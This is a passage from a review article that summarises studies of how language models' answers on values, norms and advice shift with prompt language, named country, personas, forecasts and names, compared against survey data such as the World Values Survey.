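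The difference also appeared in a practical task. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) reports that models were more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" when asked in Chinese, and one about "your future" when asked in English. Telling a model in English to take the role of a Chinese person also shifted its answers towards those it gave in Chinese.

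Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the conclusion, objecting that the original study used only 4 to 12 items per task and tested only two models. They wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5. None of the experiments showed an overall effect of language. Some models responded to language in some tasks, as GPT-4.1 did when judging the causes of behaviour and predicting how relationships would change, but no model did so consistently. Whether a model came from China or elsewhere made no overall difference either.

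This seriously challenges any claim about language models in general, but it is not a conclusive refutation, because the studies differed. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang had to write their own. They also used newer models, made the models justify each answer and chose the setting that gives the most predictable output. In the experiment on the causes of behaviour, the prompts in both languages asked for the reply of an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that such a role makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this instruction could itself have removed the effect of language.

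Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, used similar psychological tests and compared the results with known differences between people. They ran eight tasks with GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, plus two image generators for the drawing tasks, and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and language. In 18 comparisons with patterns found in people, the effect of prompt language agreed with the human pattern in 8, contradicted it in 7 and was absent in 3. The difference between the American and Chinese systems agreed with the human pattern in 7, contradicted it in 9 and was absent in 2.

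Changing the language had the expected effect when the models explained why an employee kept arriving late, a task similar to one that Lu and colleagues used. It had the opposite effect when the models described a picture. People in East Asia tend to mention more of the background than Americans do, but the models mentioned more objects in English than in Chinese. A researcher who used only one of these tasks could have reported either a convincing cultural effect or its opposite, depending on the task.

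*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) uses debate topics to compare models' scores on Hofstede's dimensions in English and Chinese, and its results are also mixed. GPT's scores differed significantly between languages in uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, while DeepSeek's differed significantly in power distance (the acceptance of unequal power) and long-term orientation. Most other combinations of model and dimension showed no significant difference.

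### Language ability and local opinion

A model's answers in a language may differ from local opinion because the model handles that language poorly. If so, better language skills should bring its answers closer to local opinion. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this idea with three of Google's Gemma models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, and none named a country.

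The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic and to write their responses, rather than to give its own views. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled each response as for or against, which gave the share in favour for each topic. The researchers compared these shares with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study using rank correlation. They also looked up each model's scores on language tests.

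Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local opinion more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. The relationship was not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and it was reversed in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help up to a threshold, after which other factors matter more, but three models per family are too few to tell whether this is right.

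A model's consistency predicted its fit with the human survey data better than its language ability did. Repeated random samples of the survey data correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models' answers to repeated questions agreed less than that, especially in languages other than English. Answers that change from one attempt to the next cannot match any population closely, and even the best fits in the study were only around 0.4. Some apparent cultural failures in smaller languages may therefore be partly noise.

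The study also tested whether answers were closer to American opinion than to opinion in places where people speak the prompt's language natively. They were for all six models in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The Dutch result seems to conflict with the high score for the Netherlands in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, but answers to Dutch prompts there matched Dutch respondents only slightly better than Americans (0.84 versus 0.81), so a change in questions or method could reverse the order. Dutch and Danish are each spoken mainly in one country, so the American lean in these languages is unlikely to come from ambiguity about which country the language indicates.

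### Why studies disagree about language

Much of the disagreement arises because a change in answers is not necessarily an improvement in accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested whether answers in two languages differed in the direction they expected from research on people. They did not test how close the answers were to those of a Chinese or American population. *LLMs and Cultural Values* and the study by Rystrøm and colleagues did compare answers with national surveys. DeepSeek's answers in Chinese moved slightly toward Chinese opinion but remained closer to American opinion. A model with this pattern can pass a test of direction and still fail a comparison with Chinese survey data.

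Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, show how large a language effect can be, but they do not test its accuracy. In July 2025, they told ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 about a friend with signs of mild depression and asked how likely the models would be to recommend a therapist, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt was in English or Chinese and set the scenario in the United States or China.

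For ChatGPT-4o, the average was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and the named country made no significant difference. For DeepSeek-V3, the average was 70 in English and 46 in Chinese, compared with 65 when the prompt named the United States and 52 when it named China. Language therefore mattered more than the named country for both models, the reverse of the finding from value surveys. The direction of the effect matches an earlier study of Chinese-English bilinguals, but Jia and colleagues had no human ratings of the same message, so we cannot tell whether 46 or 70 is closer to what a person in China would advise. The size of the effect may also be specific to the task, since DeepSeek-V3 rated the friend's depression at exactly 40 every time the prompt was in Chinese.

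The test is harder with more countries. With two, a model that responds at random has an even chance of shifting its answers in the right direction, and a crude contrast between East and West is enough to succeed. With 11, the model also has to position Brazil, Iran and Russia correctly relative to the other countries.

The choice of topic matters at least as much. Lu and colleagues studied independence and interdependence, which is close to Hofstede's individualism dimension. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, language alone worked better for individualism than for any other Hofstede dimension, with an average correlation of 0.36 and a correlation of 0.79 for GPT-4o across all 11 countries. The averages for power distance and masculinity were slightly below zero. A study of individualism in GPT could therefore find a real and accurate effect of language that does not extend to other values or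 models.

The effect of language on models' answers to political questions also depends on the topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) estimates which position counts as neutral in models' answers in 16 languages on 14 topics. The difference between two languages could shrink or reverse from one topic to the next, so no language had a fixed political lean. The researchers also compared the models' positions with World Values Survey results averaged over each language's native speakers. They found no detectable match, but noted that 16 languages are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

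Changing the language of a request can shift different models' advice in opposite directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). In one comparison, the user always stated a country, and only the language of the request changed. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference.

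These shifts are small, and with three models tested, the evidence for them is modest (p = 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini). If the shifts are real, an average over several models would show almost no effect of language even though two of the three responded to it. Eriksson and colleagues found that predictions of everyday norms also varied more in local languages, so the extra variation is not limited to value questions or personal advice.

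## Whether the model is asked to adapt, role-play or predict

Suppose a researcher wants to ask a model the survey question "How important is God in your life?", with Egypt as the target country. One option is to ask it in Arabic and add nothing. Another is to add "I am from Egypt", which gives the model information about the user but no instruction to use it. The researcher could also use a persona prompt, telling the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or a forecast prompt, asking it to predict how someone from Egypt would answer.

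The right answer can depend on whether a model is asked to adapt to a user, play a role or predict opinion. A model can reasonably give every user the same view, wherever they come from. When it plays an Egyptian or predicts what Egyptians think, however, it has to take Egyptian opinion into account. Role-play leaves it more freedom, because an Egyptian character can believably care little about God even though this would be a poor prediction for Egyptians in general. Many studies use only one kind of request, so their results may not hold for the others.

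### Four requests compared

In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues published a direct comparison of the four requests, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested four models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic with Egypt, Hindi with India and French with Canada. They collected 21,008 answers, which works out to one for each combination of model, question, pair and request, so the study cannot separate small effects from chance variation between runs.

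The sentences that named a country were also in the local language. In the table, shift magnitude is how far the answers moved from the English default, and directional alignment is how much closer they came to the survey results.

| Model | Request | Usable answers | Shift magnitude | Directional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Language only | 99.7% | 0.137 | −0.005 |
| | User's country | 96.7% | 0.166 | 0.007 |
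| | Persona | 96.9% | 0.193 | 0.031 |
| | Forecast | 96.7% | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language only | 92.5% | 0.105 | −0.010 |
| | User's country | 91.6% | 0.150 | 0.018 |
| | Persona | 92.7% | 0.192 | 0.019 |
| | Forecast | 92.7% | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language only | 85.1% | 0.128 | 0.012 |
| | User's country | 80.1% | 0.168 | 0.038 |
| | Persona | 86.1% | 0.216 | 0.059 |
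| | Forecast | 79.0% | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | Language only | 99.1% | 0.128 | −0.034 |
| | User's country | 96.6% | 0.169 | −0.007 |
| | Persona | 96.6% | 0.216 | 0.020 |
| | Forecast | 96.3% | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language moved the answers by 0.105 to 0.137, but alignment stayed between −0.034 and +0.012. Forecast prompts moved them by 0.209 to 0.261, with alignment between 0.019 and 0.075. Even the best results are modest. GPT-5.4's average distance from the survey fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270, although single answers could not have reduced it to zero.

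Forecast prompts brought answers closer to the survey than persona prompts did in all 13 language-country pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen, but in only 7 for Claude. Claude's answers shifted more with a forecast prompt than with a statement of the user's country, but were no closer to the survey.

Forecasts may have done better in the other three models because a forecast prompt gives the country's name more weight. A rough calculation fits this explanation and gives little sign that the prompt leads a model to draw on better information about the country. For GPT-5.4, subtracting the language-only figures leaves 0.056 of shift and 0.036 of alignment for the persona prompt, and 0.124 and 0.078 for the forecast prompt. The alignment gained per unit of extra shift is almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.63, and the two ratios are also fairly close within each of the other models. The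 calculation is rough because distances do not strictly add up like this, and because the study compared the language-only answers with everyone who took the survey in that language, not with one country.

### Gemini's missing answers

Gemini has the highest alignment in the table, but it gave a usable answer to only 79.0 percent of the forecast prompts. Its refusals were most common in Arabic, followed by Russian and Hindi. The missing answers could bias its score in either direction. Gemini's forecasts for the three Arabic-speaking countries improved more than those of any other model, so refusals there may have removed some of its best results. Refusals may also have removed the questions it would have got most wrong.

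If each missing answer counts as no improvement, Gemini's forecast score falls to about 0.059 and GPT-5.4's to 0.071, which reverses their ranking. The difference between Gemini's forecast and persona scores shrinks by about half, because Gemini answered more of the persona prompts. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that a model answered under both requests.

### Topics and countries that improved

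The forecast prompts worked best in the category of religion and science, where directional alignment was 0.187 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen and 0.175 for Gemini. Claude's clearest success was also in this category. Answers to questions about gender roles and about work and material security improved too, though by different amounts. Qwen gained 0.090 on gender and inclusion, and GPT-5.4 gained 0.111 on work and economic fairness.

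Trust in institutions and views on democracy were much harder to predict. Qwen's forecasts moved slightly away from the survey results on both. Forecasts from GPT-5.4 and Gemini moved toward the survey results on average in all seven categories, but they tended to do worst on questions about trust, fair elections, corruption and what is essential to democracy. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in institutions than Indians reported, and it did not predict the unusually high trust among Chinese respondents.

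Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts better than questions that depend on knowledge of particular institutions. GPT-5.4 correctly placed the Arabic-speaking countries far above the world average on religiosity, and China, Canada and Great Britain far below it, so its forecasts did not just drift towards the middle of the scale.

The countries that gained most had opinions far from the models' defaults. Jordan gained most for three of the four models, all but Claude, and forecasts for Colombia, Kenya, China, India and Egypt also did well. Great Britain, Canada and the United States gained least. For these three countries, Qwen's forecasts improved about a quarter of the answers and worsened about 40 percent, so its average alignment was negative. Similarly, on the cultural map, naming Finland moved GPT-4o away from a default that already fitted.

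The study made no off-target comparison, such as checking whether the prompt for Jordan fitted Jordanians better than the prompt for Egypt did. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, ran a related test on persona prompts with a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B. The prompts described real European Social Survey respondents from 30 countries. On questions with a normal scale direction, the median correlation across countries was 0.56 with the correct country name in the prompt.

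When the prompt gave every respondent a wrong country, the answers' correlation with the real country fell to 0.34, from 0.40 with no country named, so the model was using the name. But the answers matched the wrong country hardly any better than the real one, possibly because other details in the description still indicated where the respondent was from.

### What a statement about the user changes

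The statement "I am from Egypt" is closer to ordinary use than a persona or forecast prompt. It had a smaller effect than either in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, but this is not clearly a failure, because the prompt did not ask the model to adapt.

The effect is clearer when users ask for advice. Jeripity Venkata found that stating the user's country shifted all three models' advice towards collectivism more than writing in the local language did. Compared with English requests that named no country, stating the country shifted the advice by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations, and language alone by 0.3 to 0.8. Across all the requests, the advice was still 0.76 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than local survey answers suggest it should be. That gap is hard to interpret, because calculating it means treating survey averages and scores for written advice as equivalent, and a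 good adviser need not repeat the majority view.

Units of measurement avoid this difficulty because a country's usual units are a matter of fact. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) showed models a picture and a conversation, then asked for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. The conversations contained hints about which of ten countries the user came from, such as the name of a French shop or the format of a phone number. The models included Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and versions of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2.

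A model can infer where a user comes from without adapting its answer to that country. The best models of each family could name the user's country about 80 percent of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but they chose the country's units much less reliably. Adding "I am from" and the country's name narrowed this gap for every model except Llama.

### Names as cues

A personal name is a weaker cue than a named country, and often an unintended one. *Prompt and Prejudice*, the Princeton thesis, compared how the two affect models' answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Without any cue, the eight models' answers covered a much smaller area of the map than the eight target countries do. Naming a country often moved the answers closer to that country's position, but the effect varied greatly between models and countries, and the answers sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Personal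 names also affected the answers, but less reliably, and their effects were unrelated to those of naming a country.

Part of the reason is that many names belong to several countries. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) told five models, including Llama 3, Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4o-mini, a user's first name, chosen from 900 names from 30 countries. They then asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions, and measured how often the answers assumed a particular culture. Japanese, Korean, Russian and Indian names strongly affected the answers. With Canadian, Swedish and Swiss names, some models made fewer suggestions from the name's country than with no name.

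Models tended to link a shared name to one dominant country. For users called Mark, about 10 percent of answers leaned towards the United States and 1 percent towards Canada. When the researchers asked which countries a name might come from, the models usually included Canada for Canadian names. But when the models had to pick one country, they named a different one for 92.5 percent of these names.

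Pawar and colleagues call this flattening, although guessing a country from a name is often sensible. Far more Americans than Canadians are called Mark, so a model given only that name should guess the United States. The mistake is to treat the guess as certain and adapt the answer to it. Names are therefore a poor test of what a model has learned about a country, because a weak response may reflect uncertainty about where the user is from.

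In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to speak as members of American racial and gender groups. Self-descriptions contained fewer stereotyped words when the prompt used a weaker cue, a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", than when it used a label such as "a Hispanic woman". But names also caused misunderstandings, with some surnames common among Black Americans producing characters who lived in France.

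### Why forecasts may beat role-play

The gap between forecasts and personas may exist because a model has learned roughly how Egyptians answer but does not use that information when it answers in the first person. Another possible reason is that developers train models not to impersonate national groups, since imitations easily become caricatures. A model trained this way would stay closer to its default during role-play, even though it could imitate the group more accurately.

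GPT-5.4 and Claude answered persona and forecast prompts about equally often, and Gemini answered persona prompts more often. These rates give no sign that the models avoided personas by declining to answer. A model could still answer a persona prompt cautiously, so the rates do not rule out a trained habit of caution.

Several studies support the idea that models have cultural knowledge they don't use. Reluctance to impersonate cannot explain the wrong choices in the experiment on units, because the model only had to choose between units such as Celsius and Fahrenheit. When Miao and colleagues told models to infer the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right units at least as often as they identified the country. Smaller models still chose the right units less often than they identified the country. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026)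 reports a similar gain in translation when models first explained the culturally specific terms in a text and then used their own explanations.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but it answered green when the prompt made the Japanese context explicit. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B often recognised a cultural taboo but then failed to respect it. *The Culture Within* (2026) found evidence inside models that naming no country resembles naming the United States.

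For opinions, however, asking for a prediction does not always reveal better knowledge. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared two ways of asking Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B about opinions in 66 countries and territories. In the first, the model was told to answer as a typical respondent, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each option. In the second, it was told to state what percentage of the country's respondents would choose each option. The most likely answers under the two methods differed on 37 percent of World Values Survey questions.

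The stated percentages matched the survey better, scoring 0.84 to 0.88, while the simulated respondents scored 0.77 to 0.80. The most likely answers were about equally accurate under both requests, but the simulated respondents put too much probability on one or two options. This cannot fully explain the results for GPT-5.4 and the other models in the four-way comparison, because they gave single answers throughout. A related effect is possible, since a forecast may favour moderate options, which are closer to a divided population's answers than extreme ones are.

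Forecasting also does not always work better. Lutz and colleagues found no clear gain from describing a person in the third person instead of telling the model to be that person. Wang found no detectable difference between the two requests in how well Qwen 2.5-7B predicted individuals within a country, but its predictions were very poor under both, which left little room for a difference. In Wedgwood and colleagues' extra tests of three models built for particular languages, the forecast prompt did worse than the persona prompt for Jais (Arabic) and YandexGPT (Russian), and equally well for Airavata (Hindi).

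### A test to separate the explanations

An experiment could compare an ordinary persona prompt with two variants in the countries with the largest gains, such as Jordan and India. The first variant would ask the model to predict how people in the country answer before playing the role. The second would not ask for a prediction but would make clear that impersonation is welcome, for example because the user is an actor preparing a part. If the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it when playing a role, predicting first should close most of the gap and permission to impersonate should do little. If the model avoids impersonation, permission should help more.

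In the version with a prediction, the model might copy its own forecast when it plays the role. To prevent this, the researcher could ask it to predict answers to related questions and then have it answer a new one in the role. The researcher could also use predictions about the wrong country as a control. If they helped just as much, the benefit would come from the extra step and not from knowledge of Jordan or India.

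The forecast prompts also need rewording. Like every English prompt in the four-way comparison, they included an instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view" if unsure. That instruction suits a persona but contradicts a forecast, so it may have kept the forecasts closer to the default and made their advantage look smaller than it is.

Finally, the researcher should repeat each persona prompt dozens of times, because one imagined Jordanian can differ from the typical Jordanian without any error by the model. If the answers together matched the spread of opinion in Jordan, role-play would have seemed weak only because it was judged by a single character.

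## Whether predicted differences between societies have the right size and pattern

Forecast prompts brought most models closer to survey results than persona prompts did, so predictions of a society's average answer should show models near their best. Even these predictions can understate the differences between societies, which the spread ratio measures, or be wrong about which societies score higher, which the pattern correlation measures.

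### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues tested both size and pattern with the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios in 2023 and 2024. The scenarios combine 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, with ten situations, such as being at a party. Ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

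Each prompt named a society and a scenario and asked for the average rating that people there would give. The researchers ran each prompt five times and averaged the answers. They tested GPT-5 first and noticed that its predictions differed too little between societies and that it did better on behaviours that people consider vulgar. In April 2026 they registered both patterns as hypotheses before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both hypotheses held for all three models.

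| Model | Spread ratio | Spread ratio, corrected for noise | Pattern correlation | Pattern correlation, corrected for noise | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.44 |

The surveyed societies differed about twice as much as the models predicted. The negative offsets mean the models rated the scenarios as less acceptable than people did.

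The low correlations are the more serious problem. Suppose a model gives every society the same rating for a scenario, equal to the true average, and call its average squared error 1. If another model also has the right average but varies its ratings, with spread ratio s and pattern correlation r, its error is

1 + s² − 2rs

With the uncorrected averages in the table, this comes to 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 1.00 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. The calculation is rough because s and r vary between scenarios, but it suggests that distinguishing between societies hardly improves the models' predictions in a typical scenario. Scaling the predicted differences up to the size of the human ones would raise the error to between 1.34 and 1.54. The error is smallest when s equals r, so a forecaster with weak information should predict small differences. By that standard, the models' predicted differences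 are too large given how weak their information is.

Some behaviours are much easier for the models than others. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Largely the same behaviours were easy for all four models.

Survey respondents also said whether the main problem with a behaviour was that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Across the 15 behaviours, the share who chose "vulgar" correlated at 0.88 with the models' average accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in attitudes to vulgar behaviour than about differences in where one may read a newspaper. This explanation is plausible and fits the good results for religion and sex in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, but 15 behaviours is a small sample.

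The models also seemed more accurate for richer, more developed societies, but most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. The models reproduced more of what distinguishes Asian societies from the world average than of what distinguishes Western ones. The slopes, which would ideally be 1, were 0.26 to 0.44 for Asia and 0.18 to 0.29 for the West.

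About 70 percent of the survey's respondents were students, so it is not nationally representative, but this is unlikely to explain the weak correlations. Students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation with their ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### More variation in local languages

The main prompts were in English. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the researchers repeated the test in a language of each society's survey.

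| Model | Spread ratio, English | Spread ratio, local language | Pattern correlation, English | Pattern correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using local languages reduced the shortfall in variation by 22 to 69 percent, depending on the model. The pattern improved less, and it improved least for Claude, even though Claude's variation doubled.

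The researchers also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When the prompts about each country were in that country's language, Claude's spread ratio was 0.80, compared with 0.41 in English. But the slope linking its predicted differences to the surveyed ones barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.41. When all the prompts were in Turkish, the spread ratio was 0.74 and the slope fell to 0.24. Much of Claude's added variation was therefore unrelated to how the four societies differ. The slope rose for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but the increases could easily be due to chance.

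None of the models recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, the two countries that shared an Arabic questionnaire. Slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic ones. The comparison is hard because the Saudi survey left out the questions about kissing, the behaviour GPT-5 handled best. Even so, the models seem to rely on a general idea of Arab societies, since they could not distinguish two such different countries on everyday conduct.

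### What the default resembles

Eriksson and colleagues also collected default ratings and compared them with each model's own predictions for the 90 societies. The defaults of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were closest to their predictions for the United States. Claude's default was closest to its prediction for Australia, followed by the United States.

This is not because the models' predictions for the United States are typical. When the researchers ranked the 90 predictions by how close each was to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st. GPT-5's default was 0.11 points from its prediction for the United States and 0.19 from the average of its predictions for all societies, so it isn't a world average either.

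Yet the defaults were not especially close to the norms that Americans reported. In the survey data, the United States was between the 4th and the 24th closest society to the defaults, depending on the model. The defaults resembled the models' predictions for the United States, which differed from the survey results.

"The default is American" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. If adding "in the United States" to a prompt hardly changes the answer, the model answers for an unspecified person much as it does for an American, but Americans may not agree with that answer. Comparing defaults only with surveys may suggest a different country, as it did when GPT-4o's default was next to Finland on the cultural map.

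With default anchoring, a model's answers for other societies may stay close to its portrayal of Americans. Correcting that portrayal would then be a separate task from making the answers vary more between societies. The default does not necessarily benefit American users, since it may be based on an inaccurate picture of them.

### An average that hides compression

The spread ratios of 0.43 to 0.49 seem to contradict *LLMs and Cultural Values*, where models' answers varied between countries almost as much as people's did. On its 39 World Values Survey questions, the standard deviation across countries, divided by the average answer, averaged 0.16 to 0.20 for models and 0.21 for people.

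The results are different when the ten questions about whether actions such as abortion, divorce and suicide are justifiable are considered separately. The middle two rows of this table show averages of the study's figures for individual questions.

| Questions | People | Local language, "a human" | Local language, named nationality | English, named nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
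| Ten on whether actions are justifiable | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| The other 29 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Abortion alone | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

On the questions that divide countries most, the models' answers varied about half as much between countries as people's did. On the other questions they varied slightly more than people's, so the two errors largely cancel out in an average across questions. For example, if people's variation is 0.1 on one question and 0.5 on another, and a model's is 0.3 on both, the averages are identical even though the model triples the first difference and understates the second by 40 percent.

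Part of the excess on the other 29 questions probably comes from the form of the answers. On three of the questions about qualities to encourage in children, people's variation was 0.12 or 0.13 and the models' was 0.24 to 0.29. A model answering as one person either picks a quality or leaves it out, so its answer can flip from one country to the next, while a national average changes only as much as the share of people who pick that quality. Repeating the prompt did little to reduce these swings, because 87 percent of a model's replies to the same prompt matched its most common reply. Eriksson and colleagues asked for predictions of a national average, which do not flip in this way.

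Translation itself adds variation. On a question about whether science matters in daily life, variation in the models' answers was 0.42 when only the language changed and 0.17 when English prompts named a nationality, compared with 0.22 among people.

Dividing the variation by the average answer also distorts comparisons, because the models rated most of these actions as more acceptable than people did. On abortion, the models' average was about 5.6 and people's was 3.9. With a nationality named in English, the variation divided by the average was 0.18 for the models and 0.45 for people. In points, the variation was roughly 1.0 for the models and 1.7 for people, so the compression is milder than the divided figures suggest. For parents beating children, the models' average was lower than people's, so converting to points makes the compression look worse.

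The compression doesn't depend on this choice of measure. The gap in points between the lowest and highest country on the ten questions was generally two to four times smaller for the models than for people. The two studies' findings therefore agree on contested moral questions. They differ mainly because one study also includes many questions on which countries hardly disagree, and asks the models for one person's answer to each question.

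### The country's name in place of individual attitudes

To get variation within a country, researchers often give a model descriptions of many people and collect an answer for each. Wang gave Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B descriptions of 685 European Social Survey respondents from each of 30 countries. Each description covered 20 characteristics, including age, education, income and political orientation, and the models answered 42 questions on behalf of each respondent.

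Nearly all the useful information about differences between countries came from the country's name. With only gender, age and year of birth in the prompt, Qwen's median pattern correlation was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone did equally well. Further details did not consistently improve the correlation, and political or socioeconomic information lowered it.

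The details also did little to distinguish people within a country. The average correlation between Qwen's answers and those of the real respondents was 0.027. An ordinary regression on five characteristics reached a median correlation of 0.21 in the same survey, so these characteristics do carry some information about people's opinions. Qwen's answers for a country varied about 60 percent as much as people's, but Wang repeated the run and found that 95 percent of that variation was random, so the answers were in effect a rough estimate for each country with noise added.

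Qwen's accuracy about a country's averages did not predict its accuracy about individuals in that country. Across all questions, its averages correlated with the actual averages at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. For individuals, the correlations were 0.014 in Switzerland and 0.077 in Israel.

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries backwards. The lowest pattern correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Ten of the 11 questions have reversed scales, where a lower number means more of what the question asks about. The prompts gave most scales as number ranges, such as "1-5", with no explanation of what the numbers meant.

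Wang then labelled both ends of the scale in words for 22 of the questions. Without the labels, adding the country's name had made the rankings worse on the reversed questions. With them, it improved the rankings on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison and on all of the others, and Llama showed the same effect. Qwen had apparently associated the right attitudes with the right countries but reversed the scale. A negative correlation in a study with unlabelled scales may therefore be weak evidence about which attitudes a model associates with which countries.

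The labels did not make the country averages accurate. In the original test, Qwen's answers were too high for every country, by an average of 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. The spread ratio between countries was only 0.28. Averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours gave a better estimate of its level than Qwen did on 41 of the 42 questions. Researchers who have data from nearby countries would do better to use those data than a model of this size.

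Larger models may do better, but they can still rank societies usefully while getting the overall level wrong. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared several models with a survey of the 27 EU countries. On one outcome, Claude recovered a substantial part of the differences between countries even though its average was too low.

### How much should simulated people vary?

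A model's predictions can reasonably vary less than survey answers do. People with the same age, income and education often disagree, but a model told only these facts should predict the same middling answer for all of them if its task is to predict each person's answer as accurately as possible. To produce a realistic population, it has to reproduce their disagreement as well.

A short description also limits how much a model's answers can vary. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) points out that a model set to respond deterministically gives the same answer whenever the description and the choice on offer are the same. The narrow spread may therefore come from the experiment's design rather than from a stereotype in the model.

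Both points apply to the largest recent test, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026). It gave six models the characteristics of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents from 66 countries and territories and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. Within income groups, the standard deviation of people's real answers averaged 2.17 points, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across all six models, the predictions varied 24 to 60 percent less than the real answers.

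The models still reproduced much of the pattern of disagreement. Life satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer ones, and all six models' predictions showed this. Among people, variation in the lowest income group was 45 percent above the average across income groups, compared with 58 percent in Claude's predictions. The relationship also held within countries, though it was weaker in the models' predictions than among people.

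In a follow-up with 2,000 respondents, Powdthavee removed income from the descriptions, and the pattern in Claude's predictions hardly changed. Raising a person's stated income increased predicted satisfaction but not its spread. The model therefore seems to reproduce the pattern from other characteristics correlated with income. Such predictions could help compare groups, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many people in a country are deeply unhappy, because the models often got the shares of very low and very high scores wrong.

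Greater diversity within a country does not seem to explain why models represent some countries worse than others. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) measured how much demographic subgroups within each country differed in their answers and found no consistent relationship between these differences and the accuracy of simulations.

### Personas built from survey answers

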